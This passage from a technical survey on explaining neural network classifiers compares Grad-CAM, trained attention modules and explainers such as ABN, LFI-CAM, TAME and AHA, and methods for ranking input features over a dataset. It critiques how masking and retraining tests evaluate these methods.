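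Poolpol and colleagues compared both kinds of map on one network, although it was a transformer and classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly. When they deleted patches by leaving them out of the attention calculation, Grad-CAM had the best (lowest) area under the deletion curve, at 0.336, compared with 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights and 0.413 for Attention Rollout. However, Grad-CAM was computed for a specified class, and the attention maps were not.

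To remove this advantage, they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Its deletion area rose to 0.475, worse than that of either attention map. They infer that part of the class-specific methods' lead comes from information about the class rather than from how the methods compute importance. That is plausible, but averaging absolute values may also damage a map in other ways. A map meant to explain why a network chose a particular class should also contain information about that class, so a comparison should report both the class-specific and the averaged versions.

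The two maps also need the same breadth. Replacing each map's values with their ranks would ensure this, so a test would compare only the order of the locations. Each test needs a random order as a control, at least two ways to fill in hidden locations, and both a version that hides locations and one that reveals them. Several training runs would show whether the random starting weights affect which method does better.

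The test has to mask pixels in the image rather than cells in the last feature maps, which would favor CAM. In a ResNet-50, CAM's values are the exact contributions of those cells to the class score, so removing cells in CAM's order would give the smallest possible area under the curve of class scores. Masking pixels removes this advantage, but the result then also depends on how well a coarse grid of cells represents the pixels underneath.

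## Can an attention module be trained to produce explanations?

Researchers have trained attention modules to produce explanations, and the resulting maps often score better than Grad-CAM's on masking tests. Whether the maps are also more faithful is less clear, because some of these modules are trained to do well on the same kind of test later used to evaluate them.

The designs differ in what the training changes. Attention Branch Network and LFI-CAM train an attention map together with the classifier. TAME, T-TAME and a 2026 method called AHA leave a trained classifier unchanged and train a second model to explain it. GAIN and CAMAL train the classifier, without an attention module, until its Grad-CAM map covers the intended part of the image.

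### Training the attention map together with the classifier

An ordinary attention module learns only from the loss at the end of the network, so nothing ties its weights to a particular class. Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, add a second loss that uses the class labels more directly. Attention Branch Network (ABN) splits a network such as ResNet at an intermediate layer and works in four steps:

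1. The early layers compute feature maps $f_k$.
2. The attention branch applies more convolutional layers to them and ends with one map $A_c$ per class. The average of each map is that class's score, so $A_c$ is a class activation map for this branch.
3. A learned weighted sum merges the class maps into a single map of location weights, $m(i,j) = \sigma\big(\sum_c v_c A_c(i,j)\big)$.
4. The perception branch multiplies the early feature maps by $1 + m(i,j)$ and passes them through the remaining layers of the original network, which make the final prediction.

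Training minimises $L = L_{\text{att}} + L_{\text{per}}$, the sum of the two branches' classification losses. The class maps therefore have to classify the image by themselves, and the merged map has to help the perception branch.

Fukui and colleagues call the merged map $m$ the attention map, but it is no longer tied to a particular class. In the two-channel example, the class activation map for class A has the values 4 at the top left and 6 at the bottom right, and the map for class B has 8 and −2 in the same cells. An attention branch with these maps would predict A, mainly because of the bottom-right cell. If both merging weights are 0.5, the sums are 6 and 2 and the sigmoid gives 0.998 and 0.88, so the top-left cell ranks first in the merged map. The unmerged class maps would explain the attention branch exactly, but the perception branch makes the final prediction with its own layers.

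ABN usually improves accuracy. On ImageNet, it lowered the top-1 error of a 152-layer ResNet from 22.19 to 21.37 per cent, and to 20.77 when the network also had SE blocks. It lowered the error of a VGG-16 with batch normalisation from 26.24 to 25.55 per cent, whereas modifying the same network for CAM raised the error to 27.42.

The evidence for ABN's explanations consists of example images. Fukui and colleagues observe that ABN, CAM and Grad-CAM highlight similar regions in most of them. In a photograph of an Australian terrier and a seat belt, ABN's map highlights both objects. Fukui and colleagues count this as a success, but it could also result from merging the maps of all classes.

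In *LFI-CAM*, Lee, Park and colleagues trained several ABNs to tell cats from dogs and found that networks of similar accuracy produced very different maps for the same photograph. They suspect that two class maps give the attention branch too little information, and that merging the maps without considering each channel's importance leaves too many possible solutions.

LFI-CAM goes back to CAM's formula, a weighted sum of the last feature maps, and learns the weights. It shrinks a grey copy of the image to the size of the feature maps and multiplies it by each map, rescaled to values between 0 and 1. A small convolutional network takes all these masked copies at once and outputs one number $w_k$ per channel. The attention map is

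$$L(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k(i,j)\Big).$$

The network rescales this map, adds 1 to it, and multiplies the activations of a chosen convolutional layer by the result. LFI-CAM takes its masks from Score-CAM but processes them together instead of running the classifier once per channel.

Unlike CAM's weight $w_k^c$, LFI-CAM's $w_k$ is not specific to a class. Training uses only the final classification loss, with no extra loss to tie $w_k$ to a contribution, so $w_k$ settles at whatever value makes the multiplied activations easier to classify. Lee and colleagues present the map as an explanation of the most probable class, but they calculate it without using that class. The learned "feature importance" is therefore open to the same objections as SE weights.

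The table gives their top-1 errors on ImageNet in per cent, with the number of parameters in millions in brackets.

| Network | No module | ABN | LFI-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.24 (11.2) | 28.98 (21.6) | 27.75 (17.5) |
| ResNet-50 | 23.87 (23.3) | 23.10 (43.6) | 22.71 (43.1) |
| ResNet-152 | 21.69 (58.2) | 21.40 (78.2) | 21.95 (77.7) |

The gains are largest for the smallest network, and LFI-CAM makes ResNet-152 slightly worse. Some of the improvement may come from the parameters the modules add. An ordinary ResNet-34 has 21.3 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-18 with ABN. Its error is 26.69 per cent, which is lower than ResNet-18's with either module.

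Lee and colleagues measured stability by training six networks on the same data, with learning rates from 0.07 to 0.12, and comparing the strongly highlighted areas of the most accurate network with those of the other five. On three datasets with few classes, the average overlap was at least 60 per cent for LFI-CAM and about 30 per cent for ABN. ABN's low overlap is a good reason to be cautious about its maps, but LFI-CAM's higher overlap doesn't show that its maps are faithful. Separately trained networks may use different evidence, and a method that always marked the centre of the image would be perfectly stable. Lee and colleagues ran no masking test. In the embryo study, ABN had the worst deletion area of the nine maps.

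Using either design to explain an existing network, such as a ResNet-50, requires retraining it with the extra branch. The explanation then applies to the retrained network rather than the original one.

### Training an explainer for a frozen classifier

*TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2023) raises this objection to ABN and to Jetley and colleagues' module. TAME keeps the trained classifier's weights fixed and adds a module that reads its feature maps at three depths. At each depth, a 1×1 convolution mixes the channels, and the module enlarges the result to the size of the finest grid. Another 1×1 convolution combines the three results into 1,000 maps, one per ImageNet class, and a sigmoid limits their values to between 0 and 1. For ResNet-50, these added layers have about 9 million weights.

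TAME's attention map never multiplies the classifier's activations. During training, it multiplies the image instead:

1. The classifier processes the image, and the module produces its maps.
2. The training program selects the map for the class that the classifier predicted, even if the prediction is wrong.
3. It enlarges this map, multiplies the image by it and runs the classifier again on the result.
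4. It updates the module's weights to reduce the loss

$$L = 1.5\,\mathrm{CE} + 2\,\mathrm{Area} + 0.01\,\mathrm{Var}.$$

CE is the usual classification loss for the masked image, with the classifier's original prediction as the label. CE alone would allow a map that was 1 everywhere, so the area term penalises broad maps. It raises each value to the power 0.3, so a value of 0.1 adds about half as much to the loss as a value of 1, which discourages faint marks all over the image. The last term sums the squared differences between neighbouring values to keep the map smooth.

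After training, a single forward pass gives both the prediction and the map. Ntrougkas and colleagues tested TAME on 2,000 ImageNet images by measuring the average drop (lower is better), once with the whole map and once with only the 15 per cent of pixels with the highest values. The table also includes L-CAM, an earlier method that trains attention on only the last feature maps.

| Method | VGG-16, whole map | VGG-16, top 15% | ResNet-50, whole map | ResNet-50, top 15% | Forward passes (VGG-16 / ResNet-50) |
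|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 32.12 | 84.15 | 13.61 | 78.61 | 1 / 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.75 | 82.72 | 13.63 | 79.58 | 1 / 1 |
| Score-CAM | 27.75 | 75.70 | 11.01 | 78.72 | 512 / 2,048 |
| RISE | 8.74 | 78.70 | 11.12 | 82.05 | 4,000 / 8,000 |
| L-CAM | 12.15 | 74.23 | 11.09 | 79.41 | 1 / 1 |
| TAME | 9.33 | 73.29 | 7.81 | 78.58 | 1 / 1 |

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ also need a backward pass. TAME did much better than both on VGG-16, and roughly as well as RISE with a tiny fraction of the computation per image. On ResNet-50, its lead over Grad-CAM almost disappeared when only the top 15 per cent of pixels remained visible.

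A trained module needs little compute per map, but training it takes a lot. Eight epochs over 1.3 million images, with two forward passes per image, require about 21 million forward passes, as many as RISE needs to produce some 5,000 maps for VGG-16. Training also requires backward passes, and every new classifier needs its own module.

*T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) extends the method to vision transformers. ViT-B-16, for example, represents an image as 196 patches, each described by 768 numbers, plus one vector for classification. T-TAME includes an adapter that converts this representation into a form the same kind of module can use. Ntrougkas and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16 and report that its single-pass maps equal or beat those of compute-intensive perturbation methods, which repeatedly alter the image.

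In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) go further and train an explainer directly on the deletion and insertion areas. Their method, AHA (Amortized Hybrid Attribution), also explains a frozen classifier, but its explainer uses features from DINOv3, a separate pretrained vision transformer, instead of the classifier's activations. A trained decoder turns these features and the name of a class into an attribution map, which is not a set of attention weights.

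The obstacle is sorting. A deletion test depends only on the order of the regions, and a small change to the map usually leaves the order as it was, so there is no useful gradient. Schinagl and colleagues replace the strict order with a soft one. They compare the value $a_i$ of each of $n$ regions with evenly spaced targets $p_j$ for the ranks (1 for first place, down to $1/n$ for last) and compute

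$$\exp\!\big(-(a_i - p_j)^2/\tau\big),$$

where $\tau$ controls how soft the order is. They then rescale the rows and columns of this table repeatedly until each adds up to 1. During training, they also add random noise so that the explainer tries different orders.

With two regions, the targets are 1 and 0.5. Suppose that the map gives the regions 0.9 and 0.6, that $\tau$ is 0.1 and that there is no noise. The first region then gets an 82 per cent share of first place and the second gets 18 per cent. The first deletion step removes 82 per cent of one region and 18 per cent of the other. If the values were 0.76 and 0.74, the shares would be about 52 and 48 per cent. The shares change smoothly with the map, so the training program can calculate how to improve it. The loss is

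$$L = \text{deletion area} - \text{insertion area} + \text{a penalty for isolated peaks}.$$

The table gives averages for the predicted class over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and three ways of filling in hidden pixels. ConvNeXt Small is a convolutional network. TIS removes subsets of a transformer's patches, and MDA searches for the best order of patches separately for each image. In the last row, AHA's decoder takes three extra training steps on each test image.

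| Method | ViT-B/16 deletion ↓ | ViT-B/16 insertion ↑ | ConvNeXt deletion ↓ | ConvNeXt insertion ↑ | Seconds per map, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.275 | 0.627 | 0.014 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | – | – | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | – | – | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.174 | 0.591 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.158 | 0.608 | 0.547 |

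AHA performs much better than Grad-CAM on the transformer. On the convolutional network, AHA has a much better deletion area, but Grad-CAM has the best insertion area, even though AHA was trained on that measure. Training one explainer took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors.

### Training the classifier to look elsewhere

Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) observe in *Tell Me Where to Look* that a classifier often relies on a small, distinctive part of an object, or on its usual surroundings, such as the water around a boat. Their Guided Attention Inference Network (GAIN) changes this during training. They use "attention" to mean a Grad-CAM map, computed for each class present in the image. The survey *Visual Attention Methods in Deep Learning* (2022) nevertheless lists GAIN among attention methods, under "category-based attentions".

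In each training step, GAIN computes the map $A^c$, erases the area where it is high and runs the same network on what is left:

$$I^{*c} = I - T(A^c)\odot I, \qquad L = L_{\text{cl}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_c S_c(I^{*c}).$$

$T$ is a steep sigmoid that turns the map into a nearly black-and-white mask, $L_{\text{cl}}$ is the classification loss, and $n$ is the number of classes present. The second term is high when the network still recognises the object after the erasure. Training can reduce it only by spreading the map to the rest of the evidence or by making the network stop using the evidence outside the map. An extended version adds the squared difference between the map and an outline drawn by a person.

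Li and colleagues used GAIN's maps to train a second network that outlines objects in PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. On the validation images, the average overlap with the true outlines was 50.7 per cent with the earlier method they built on and 55.3 per cent with GAIN's maps. It rose to 58.3 per cent when GAIN also trained on 200 hand-drawn outlines and to 60.5 per cent with 1,464. GAIN's maps evidently cover objects better, as outlining requires, but the overlap doesn't measure whether the classifier uses everything the maps cover.

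Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, likewise use "attention" for a Grad-CAM map, and they compare it with a segmentation mask, an outline of the object that many datasets now include. If $\alpha$ is the average value of the map inside the mask and $\beta$ the average outside it, the loss for one image is

$$L = L_{\text{cl}} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha),$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in their experiments. The second term rewards highlighting the object and penalises highlighting anything else.

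Grad-CAM would normally need a separate backward pass for every image. Hundal and colleagues add up the class scores of a batch and run one backward pass from the sum, which gives the same gradients as long as no image's score depends on another image's activations. Training took up to 5 per cent longer for ResNet-18 and 30 to 73 per cent longer for five larger or more complex networks. Prediction time did not change.

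The table compares ResNet-18 with and without CAMAL, including the overlap between its maps and the masks. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, CAMAL | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 14.4 | 33.9 | 80.1 | 84.1 |
| Cats and dogs by breed | 10.8 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| Flowers | 9.6 | 70.0 | 90.1 | 92.4 |

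Accuracy rose for most of the six networks, but it doesn't seem to depend closely on overlap. Hundal and colleagues also trained networks to match rough maps from CLIP, a general model of images and text. On the pet photographs, an EfficientNet trained this way had an accuracy of 85.7 per cent and an overlap of 4.4, compared with 85.4 per cent and 71.3 with CAMAL.

The paper's main gain in faithfulness, over 35 per cent, is measured against the networks guided by CLIP. Compared with ordinary training, CAMAL lowered the deletion area by 13.6 per cent and raised the insertion area by 6.4 per cent. As in the embryo study, even these smaller differences may partly reflect how the networks respond to masking.

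The word "attention" thus refers to different calculations, and the maps explain different networks:

| Design | What "attention" refers to | What the training changes | Which network the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABN | Location weights merged from class maps | Classifier and module | A new one |
| LFI-CAM | A weighted sum of feature maps, used as location weights | Classifier and module | A new one |
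| TAME, T-TAME | A map for each class that masks the image during training | Module only | The original |
| AHA | Nothing; the output is an attribution map | Decoder only | The original |
| GAIN, CAMAL | A Grad-CAM map | Classifier | A new one |

### Does the training only teach the test?

A module trained on masked images may learn to do well on masking tests without learning what the classifier used. TAME is open to this objection because its main loss is lower when the classifier keeps its prediction for the masked image, and average drop measures nearly the same thing. Ntrougkas and colleagues also chose the final version of each module by its average drop and increase in confidence on separate validation images.

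Ntrougkas and colleagues' own experiments show that a good score can be misleading. Without the skip connections in its module, TAME had a lower average drop on ResNet-50 with the whole map (5.70 instead of 7.81) but a much higher one with the top 15 per cent of pixels (89.32 instead of 78.58). A similar variant for VGG-16 produced visibly more diffuse maps. The researchers therefore give most weight to the 15 per cent test, in which every method reveals the same number of pixels, so broader maps gain no advantage by revealing more of the image. However, this test still measures only the effect of revealing regions, and they report no test that hides them.

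Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer trained on single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the classifier, much as tiny changes turned a dog into an airliner. They therefore train on regions 8 to 32 pixels wide and vary the grid at random. To show that AHA learned more than its objective, they also tested it on measures that it had not trained on:

- On ROAD, AHA scored 0.555, TIS 0.543 and MDA 0.498.
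- On MAS, which also takes the size of the map's values into account, AHA scored 0.471, behind MDA at 0.497 but well ahead of TIS at 0.230.
- The overlap with object outlines was 0.667 for AHA, 0.702 for MDA and 0.586 for TIS.

The first two results make it unlikely that AHA merely exploits one way of blacking out pixels. But ROAD and MAS are still masking tests, and overlap with an object measures plausibility.

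Schinagl and colleagues ran a more demanding test with a planted shortcut. They retrained a transformer with a white circle in every training image of sunglasses, after which it classified all sunglasses images with a circle correctly. They then applied an AHA explainer, trained on the original transformer, to the altered one. Its first map highlighted the usual features of the class and not the circle. After up to five extra training steps on the test image with the altered transformer, the highlighting moved to the circle. The extra steps can therefore reveal what a particular network uses, but AHA's fast, single-pass map still describes the network it was trained on after that network has changed.

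Another of their experiments suggests that much of AHA's map isn't specific to any one network. They used an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 to explain ViT-B/16. Its insertion area minus its deletion area was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for the explainer trained for ViT-B/16 and 0.624 for MDA, which was optimised for ViT-B/16 itself. Schinagl and colleagues present this as an advantage, since related networks probably rely on similar evidence. The result also means that an explainer can score well largely by locating objects, which is a drawback when the purpose is to find out whether one network uses the object or the snow behind it.

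A classifier trained with CAMAL or the extended version of GAIN may learn to produce the map people want without changing what it relies on. This is possible because Grad-CAM uses the scores before softmax. In the earlier pair of networks with identical probabilities, adding the same term to both class scores changed the map for class A from 4 and 6 to 20 and 6. If a person's mask covers only the top-left cell and each map is divided by its maximum, CAMAL's $\beta - \alpha$ is −0.33 for the first network and −0.90 for the second. Training would therefore favour the second network, although both make the same predictions.

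A network could also satisfy the mask while still using the background, because the loss controls only where the final activations are. Cells in the last feature maps also respond to pixels outside their own area, so a cell over a boat can carry information about the water around it.

Hundal and colleagues' best reply is that accuracy often rose and that the maps did better on deletion and insertion tests, which use probabilities. A term shared by all the class scores can't explain the gain in accuracy. Replacing the backgrounds of the test images would show more directly whether the network had stopped using the background.

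## How can either approach rank input features over a whole dataset?

A satellite operator who can transmit only 20 of 200 wavelength bands needs one ranking of the bands for the whole dataset, but Grad-CAM and most attention modules give a separate set of scores for each input. To get one ranking, researchers match each score to a named variable and then combine the scores from many examples, and both steps can change the order.

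### Matching positions to variables

To rank input features over a whole dataset, each position has to refer to the same variable in every example. Photographs don't meet this condition, because the top-left cell may contain sky in one and a cat's ear in the next. In a spectrum, position 40 is always the same wavelength. The columns of a table, such as age and blood pressure, have no natural order, so someone has to assign each column a position before a convolutional network can process the table.

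Each position should also depend on few neighbouring variables. Suppose each block of a network applies a filter five bands wide and then keeps the larger of each pair of neighbouring values. Each value depends on 6 neighbouring bands after one block, 16 after two, and 76 after four. Four blocks also shrink a spectrum of 103 bands to only 6 values. Interpolating these back to 103 values gives every band a score, but the differences between neighbouring bands then come from the interpolation, not the network.

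### Combining the scores of many examples

Suppose three sensors on a gearbox each have their own position in the map, and a network computes a score for "fault". The table shows each sensor's contribution to that score in three recordings, followed by three different averages. The last column is the average after applying the ReLU and then dividing each recording's values by the largest one.

| Sensor | Recording 1 | Recording 2 | Recording 3 | Mean | Mean after ReLU | Mean after ReLU and rescaling |
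|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.50 |
| Vibration | 12 | −8 | 0 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| Current | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.64 |

Each way of averaging ranks a different sensor first. Vibration strongly raises the score in the first recording and lowers it in the second, so its contributions partly cancel in the plain mean. The ReLU removes the negative contribution. Rescaling gives the third recording, which contains almost no evidence of a fault, as much influence as the first.

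The plain mean shows which sensors raise the score on balance, and a mean of absolute values would show which ones move it most in either direction. Rescaling is harder to justify for a ranking because it discards the strength of the evidence. None of these averages shows which sensors help to tell recordings apart. A sensor that added 5 to every recording's score would have the highest plain mean but carry no information about faults.

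### Table columns as pixels

*VG-TIE* (Chushig-Muzo, López-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) turns each row of a table into an image of 64 by 64 pixels and trains a small convolutional network to classify the images. It uses principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns of variation in a dataset, to choose a fixed pixel for each column. The dot at that pixel is green if the row's value is above the column's average and red if it is below, and larger deviations make it brighter. Blue lines connect some of the dots according to a rule that compares the columns' values.

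After training, they compute a Grad-CAM map $H$ for each image and rescale it to values between 0 and 1. The local score of column $j$ in example $i$ is the map's value at the column's pixel times the brightness $I$ of that pixel:

$$\phi_j^{(i)} = H^{(i)}(r_j, c_j)\; I^{(i)}(r_j, c_j).$$

The global importance $\Phi_j$ is the average of these scores over all examples. They also average over each of the two classes separately and take the difference:

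$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \phi_j^{(i)}, \qquad \Delta_j = \Phi_j^{(1)} - \Phi_j^{(0)}.$$

On a diabetes dataset with 768 patients and 8 columns, glucose ranked first by $\Phi_j$, by $\Delta_j$, by the blue lines alone, and by random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees. The number of pregnancies ranked high by $\Delta_j$ but low in the tree models. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 columns, the largest measured perimeter, area and radius ranked at the top in all five rankings.

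These rankings are medically plausible, but their agreement with tree models doesn't show what the convolutional network used, and Chushig-Muzo and colleagues didn't check by retraining the network on the top-ranked columns. The layout also limits what Grad-CAM can distinguish, because it places related columns close together. The tumour's radius, perimeter and area, for example, share one corner of the image. If each of the network's three convolutional blocks halves the resolution, one cell of the last feature maps covers 8 by 8 pixels. Columns within that cell would get almost the same Grad-CAM value, so their order would depend mainly on the brightness of their dots.

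Multiplying by brightness also means that a column at its average scores close to zero, because it has no bright dot, even if an average value is strong evidence for a class. The difference $\Delta_j$ can be misleading too. If high glucose supports "diabetic" and low glucose supports "healthy", glucose could have an average score of 0.6 in both classes. Its $\Delta_j$ would then be zero, which Chushig-Muzo and colleagues interpret as less discriminative, although glucose might separate the classes perfectly.

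### Tumour cells moving through a channel

Time steps in a recording are ordered but may not correspond between examples. In *Data-Efficient and Interpretable Classification of Circulating Tumor Cell Phenotypes in Microfluidic Devices*, Su, Wang and Liang (2026) trained a network to tell soft tumour cells from hard ones by their paths through a channel filled with tiny posts. They used 516 simulated paths. One branch of the network processes a cell's position over time, and another processes its velocity.

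Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer of each branch gives a score for every time step, with little blur because each value depends on only about 8 steps. But at step 100, one cell may be near the channel entrance and another much further along. Su and colleagues therefore divided the channel into a grid of boxes and ranked the boxes instead of the time steps, using the average score of all the path points in each box.

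The highest-scoring places differed between soft and hard cells and were more concentrated for velocity than for position. Su and colleagues infer that the network relies mainly on short segments of each path. The evidence for this is limited because the maps come from a single trained network with 91 per cent accuracy, and the subset of paths that crossed the whole channel included only 14 hard cells. The researchers also didn't retrain the network without the highlighted places. If the time steps are equally long, a box average also gives slow cells more influence because they leave more points in each box.

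The heat maps can't rank velocity against position, because the maps for the two inputs come from separate layers with separate scales. They also can't rank the three coordinates within a branch, because the first filter combines them. Su and colleagues compared velocity and position by retraining the network on each. They measured performance as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network scores a random cell of one type higher for that type than a random cell of the other. The area was 0.93 with both inputs, 0.91 with velocity alone, and significantly lower with position alone. They conclude that the Grad-CAM maps show velocity is the stronger predictor, but the evidence for this comes from retraining.

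### Attention weights for wavelength bands

A hyperspectral image records light in a hundred or more narrow wavelength bands for each pixel. Researchers who use these images to classify land often want to keep only the most useful bands.

*Hyperspectral Band Selection Using Attention-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ribalta, Tulczyjew and colleagues, 2018) classifies each pixel from its spectrum, using two to four blocks with the filter and pooling sizes from the example above. An attention module after each block merges the feature maps into one row, then applies a ReLU and a softmax along the spectrum to get the weights. The module multiplies the feature maps by these weights, averages them over the spectrum and makes its own class prediction. The network's final prediction is the sum of the modules' predictions and the main classifier's, each weighted by a learned confidence score.

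The ranking came from training each network 30 times on random splits of the data and averaging the attention weights. An outlier detection algorithm then selected the bands with unusually high averages. The table shows how many bands remained at three settings of the algorithm for two scenes, farmland in Salinas Valley and the campus of Pavia University.

| Outlier rate setting | Salinas, bands kept of 204 | Pavia, bands kept of 103 |
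|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28 | 9 |
| 0.03 | 29 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 38 | 28 |

A rate of 0.01 should select about two of the 204 Salinas bands, but 28 were selected. This may be because neighbouring bands have almost the same value after the coarse attention maps are enlarged, so a single peak selects a whole group of bands.

With fewer bands, average accuracy fell by a small but statistically significant amount. For most types of land cover the differences were negligible, especially for the convolutional networks at rates of 0.03 or more. Ribalta and colleagues got similar results with bands from three other selection methods, but their method was much faster than two of them. They don't report a comparison with random or evenly spaced bands. As the number of bands grew, the classifiers came to perform about the same with every selection method.

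They acknowledge that one competing method had an unfair advantage because it selected bands using the labels of test pixels. Their own averages may have a similar problem. A pixel in the test set for one split is usually available for training in others, so the averaged weights can contain information about it.

Cai, Liu and Cai (2019), in *BS-Nets*, avoid the blur by placing the attention module at the input, where every band has its own sigmoid weight. The next layers don't classify the pixel. They try to reconstruct the full spectrum $x$ from the weighted bands, and training minimises

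$$L = \frac{1}{2S}\sum_{n=1}^{S}\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{n=1}^{S}\lVert w_n\rVert_1,$$

where $S$ is the number of training samples, $\hat{x}_n$ is the reconstruction and $w_n$ contains the band weights. The second term, with $\lambda = 0.01$, pushes the weights towards zero. After training, Cai and colleagues average each band's weight over all samples and keep the bands with the highest averages.

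This ranking requires no class labels, but it favours bands that help reconstruct other bands, so a band useful only for telling two crops apart could rank low. The later layers can also compensate for a small weight, as they can with SE weights, so the penalty doesn't give the weights a fixed scale.

Cai and colleagues tested two versions, BS-Net-FC with fully connected layers and BS-Net-Conv with convolutions over small patches of the image. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 5 per cent of the labelled pixels using the top 15 bands, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives the percentage of test pixels classified correctly (the paper's labels for overall and class-averaged accuracy appear to be swapped). It also compares the overlap between the two published lists of 15 bands with the overlap expected between two random lists.

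| Scene | Total bands | Bands on both lists | Expected by chance | Accuracy, BS-Net-FC (%) | Accuracy, BS-Net-Conv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Pines | 200 | 1 | 1.1 | 69.58 | 75.53 |
| Pavia University | 103 | 4 | 2.2 | 91.77 | 90.87 |
| Salinas | 204 | 2 | 1.1 | 92.61 | 92.74 |

Both versions did better than the six other selection methods on all three scenes. Their lists overlap hardly more than random lists would, but give almost the same accuracy for Pavia and Salinas. The selected bands are evidently useful, but they aren't the only important ones. Exact overlap is a strict measure, since one list may contain band 65 and the other its near-duplicate, band 66.

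### Selecting variables one at a time

Averaged attention weights score all variables at once, so five nearly identical bands can take the top five places. Yasuda, Bateni and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection*, avoid this by repeating the selection, each time taking into account the variables they have already chosen:

1. Multiply every selected variable by 1 and every other variable $i$ by $\exp(w_i)/\sum_j \exp(w_j)$, where the sum covers the variables not yet selected.
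2. Train the network and the attention parameters $w_i$ together.
3. Select the variable with the largest $w_i$ among those not yet selected.
4. Repeat until there are $k$ variables.

Sequential Attention's parameters $w_i$ are the same for every example, so there are no local scores to average. The method approximates greedy forward selection, which at each step adds the variable that reduces the loss most. To choose 50 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, greedy selection would train almost 38,000 models. Sequential Attention would train 50 models, but Yasuda and colleagues trained only one in their experiments, dividing its training time into 50 parts.

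They prove what the attention weights measure for a modified version of the method in linear regression. This version multiplies each variable by $w_i$ directly, without the softmax, and adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_i^2 + \theta_i^2)$, where $\theta_i$ is the model's own coefficient. The prediction depends only on the product $\beta_i = w_i\theta_i$. For a given product, the penalty is smallest when $w_i$ and $\theta_i$ have the same absolute value:

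$$\min_{w_i\theta_i = \beta_i} \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(w_i^2 + \theta_i^2) = \lambda\,|\beta_i|.$$

The attention weights therefore have the same effect as the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients and sets many of them to zero. If the penalty is just weak enough to let in one new variable, it is the one most strongly correlated with the part of the target that the selected variables can't predict. Orthogonal matching pursuit, an established selection algorithm, uses the same rule, so the two methods select the same variables, apart from ties.

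The proof shows that these weights indicate roughly how much a variable adds to those already selected, a clear meaning that SE weights lack. The proof doesn't cover the softmax version or neural networks, although Yasuda and colleagues found almost the same accuracy when they replaced the softmax with other formulas.

In tests on six datasets, Sequential Attention and the other methods each selected 50 variables for a network with one hidden layer, with accuracy averaged over five trials. Sequential Attention matched or beat the others, including two earlier methods based on neural networks. On advertising data with 39 variables and over three billion examples, it outperformed them when at least 15 variables were selected.

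### Two copies of the same variable

Rankings can change from one training run to the next when variables are duplicated. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, $x_3$ is independent of them, and all three have an average of 0 and a spread of 1. The target is $4x_1 + 3x_3$. A linear model with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ predicts it perfectly whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 4$ and $w_3 = 3$.

The loss has the same gradient for $w_1$ and $w_2$, so training changes both by the same amount and preserves the difference between them. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 2.2 and 1.8. The random starting values alone determine which copy ranks higher. The table gives each variable's importance, measured in the first two rows as weight times spread.

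| Situation | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Third variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model divides the weight evenly | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The model uses only copy 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| One heat-map cell covers both copies | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Typical error after retraining without the variable | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The third variable can rank first, second or last. Sequential Attention would probably select one copy first, the third variable second and the other copy last, because it adds nothing once the first copy is in the model.

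Averaging importance over training runs can rank a variable too low when the data contains a copy of it. If half the runs use only copy 1 and the other half use only copy 2, each copy has an average importance of 2 and the third variable comes first, even though one of the copies ranks above it in every run. Treating the copies as a group is more informative. Removing both copies and retraining gives a typical error of 4, compared with 3 when only the third variable is removed. For real data, researchers can group strongly correlated variables before ranking them and report how often each group appears near the top across runs.

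### Testing a ranking by retraining

Whichever approach produces a ranking, the same test can show whether it identifies useful variables:

1. Compute the ranking from the training data only.
2. Retrain the network on the top $k$ variables, for several values of $k$, and measure its accuracy on the test data. Do the same without the top $k$.
3. Repeat this with random sets of $k$ variables and with a simple rule, such as evenly spaced bands or the variables most correlated with the label.
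4. Repeat everything with different random starting weights and different splits of the data.

Retraining avoids the unfamiliar inputs of ordinary masking tests, but the result describes the new network, not the original one.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this kind of test for heat maps as remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They first demonstrated it on artificial data with 16 variables, only 4 of them informative. When they removed the uninformative variables first, the worst possible order, the original model's accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they had removed all 12 uninformative variables.

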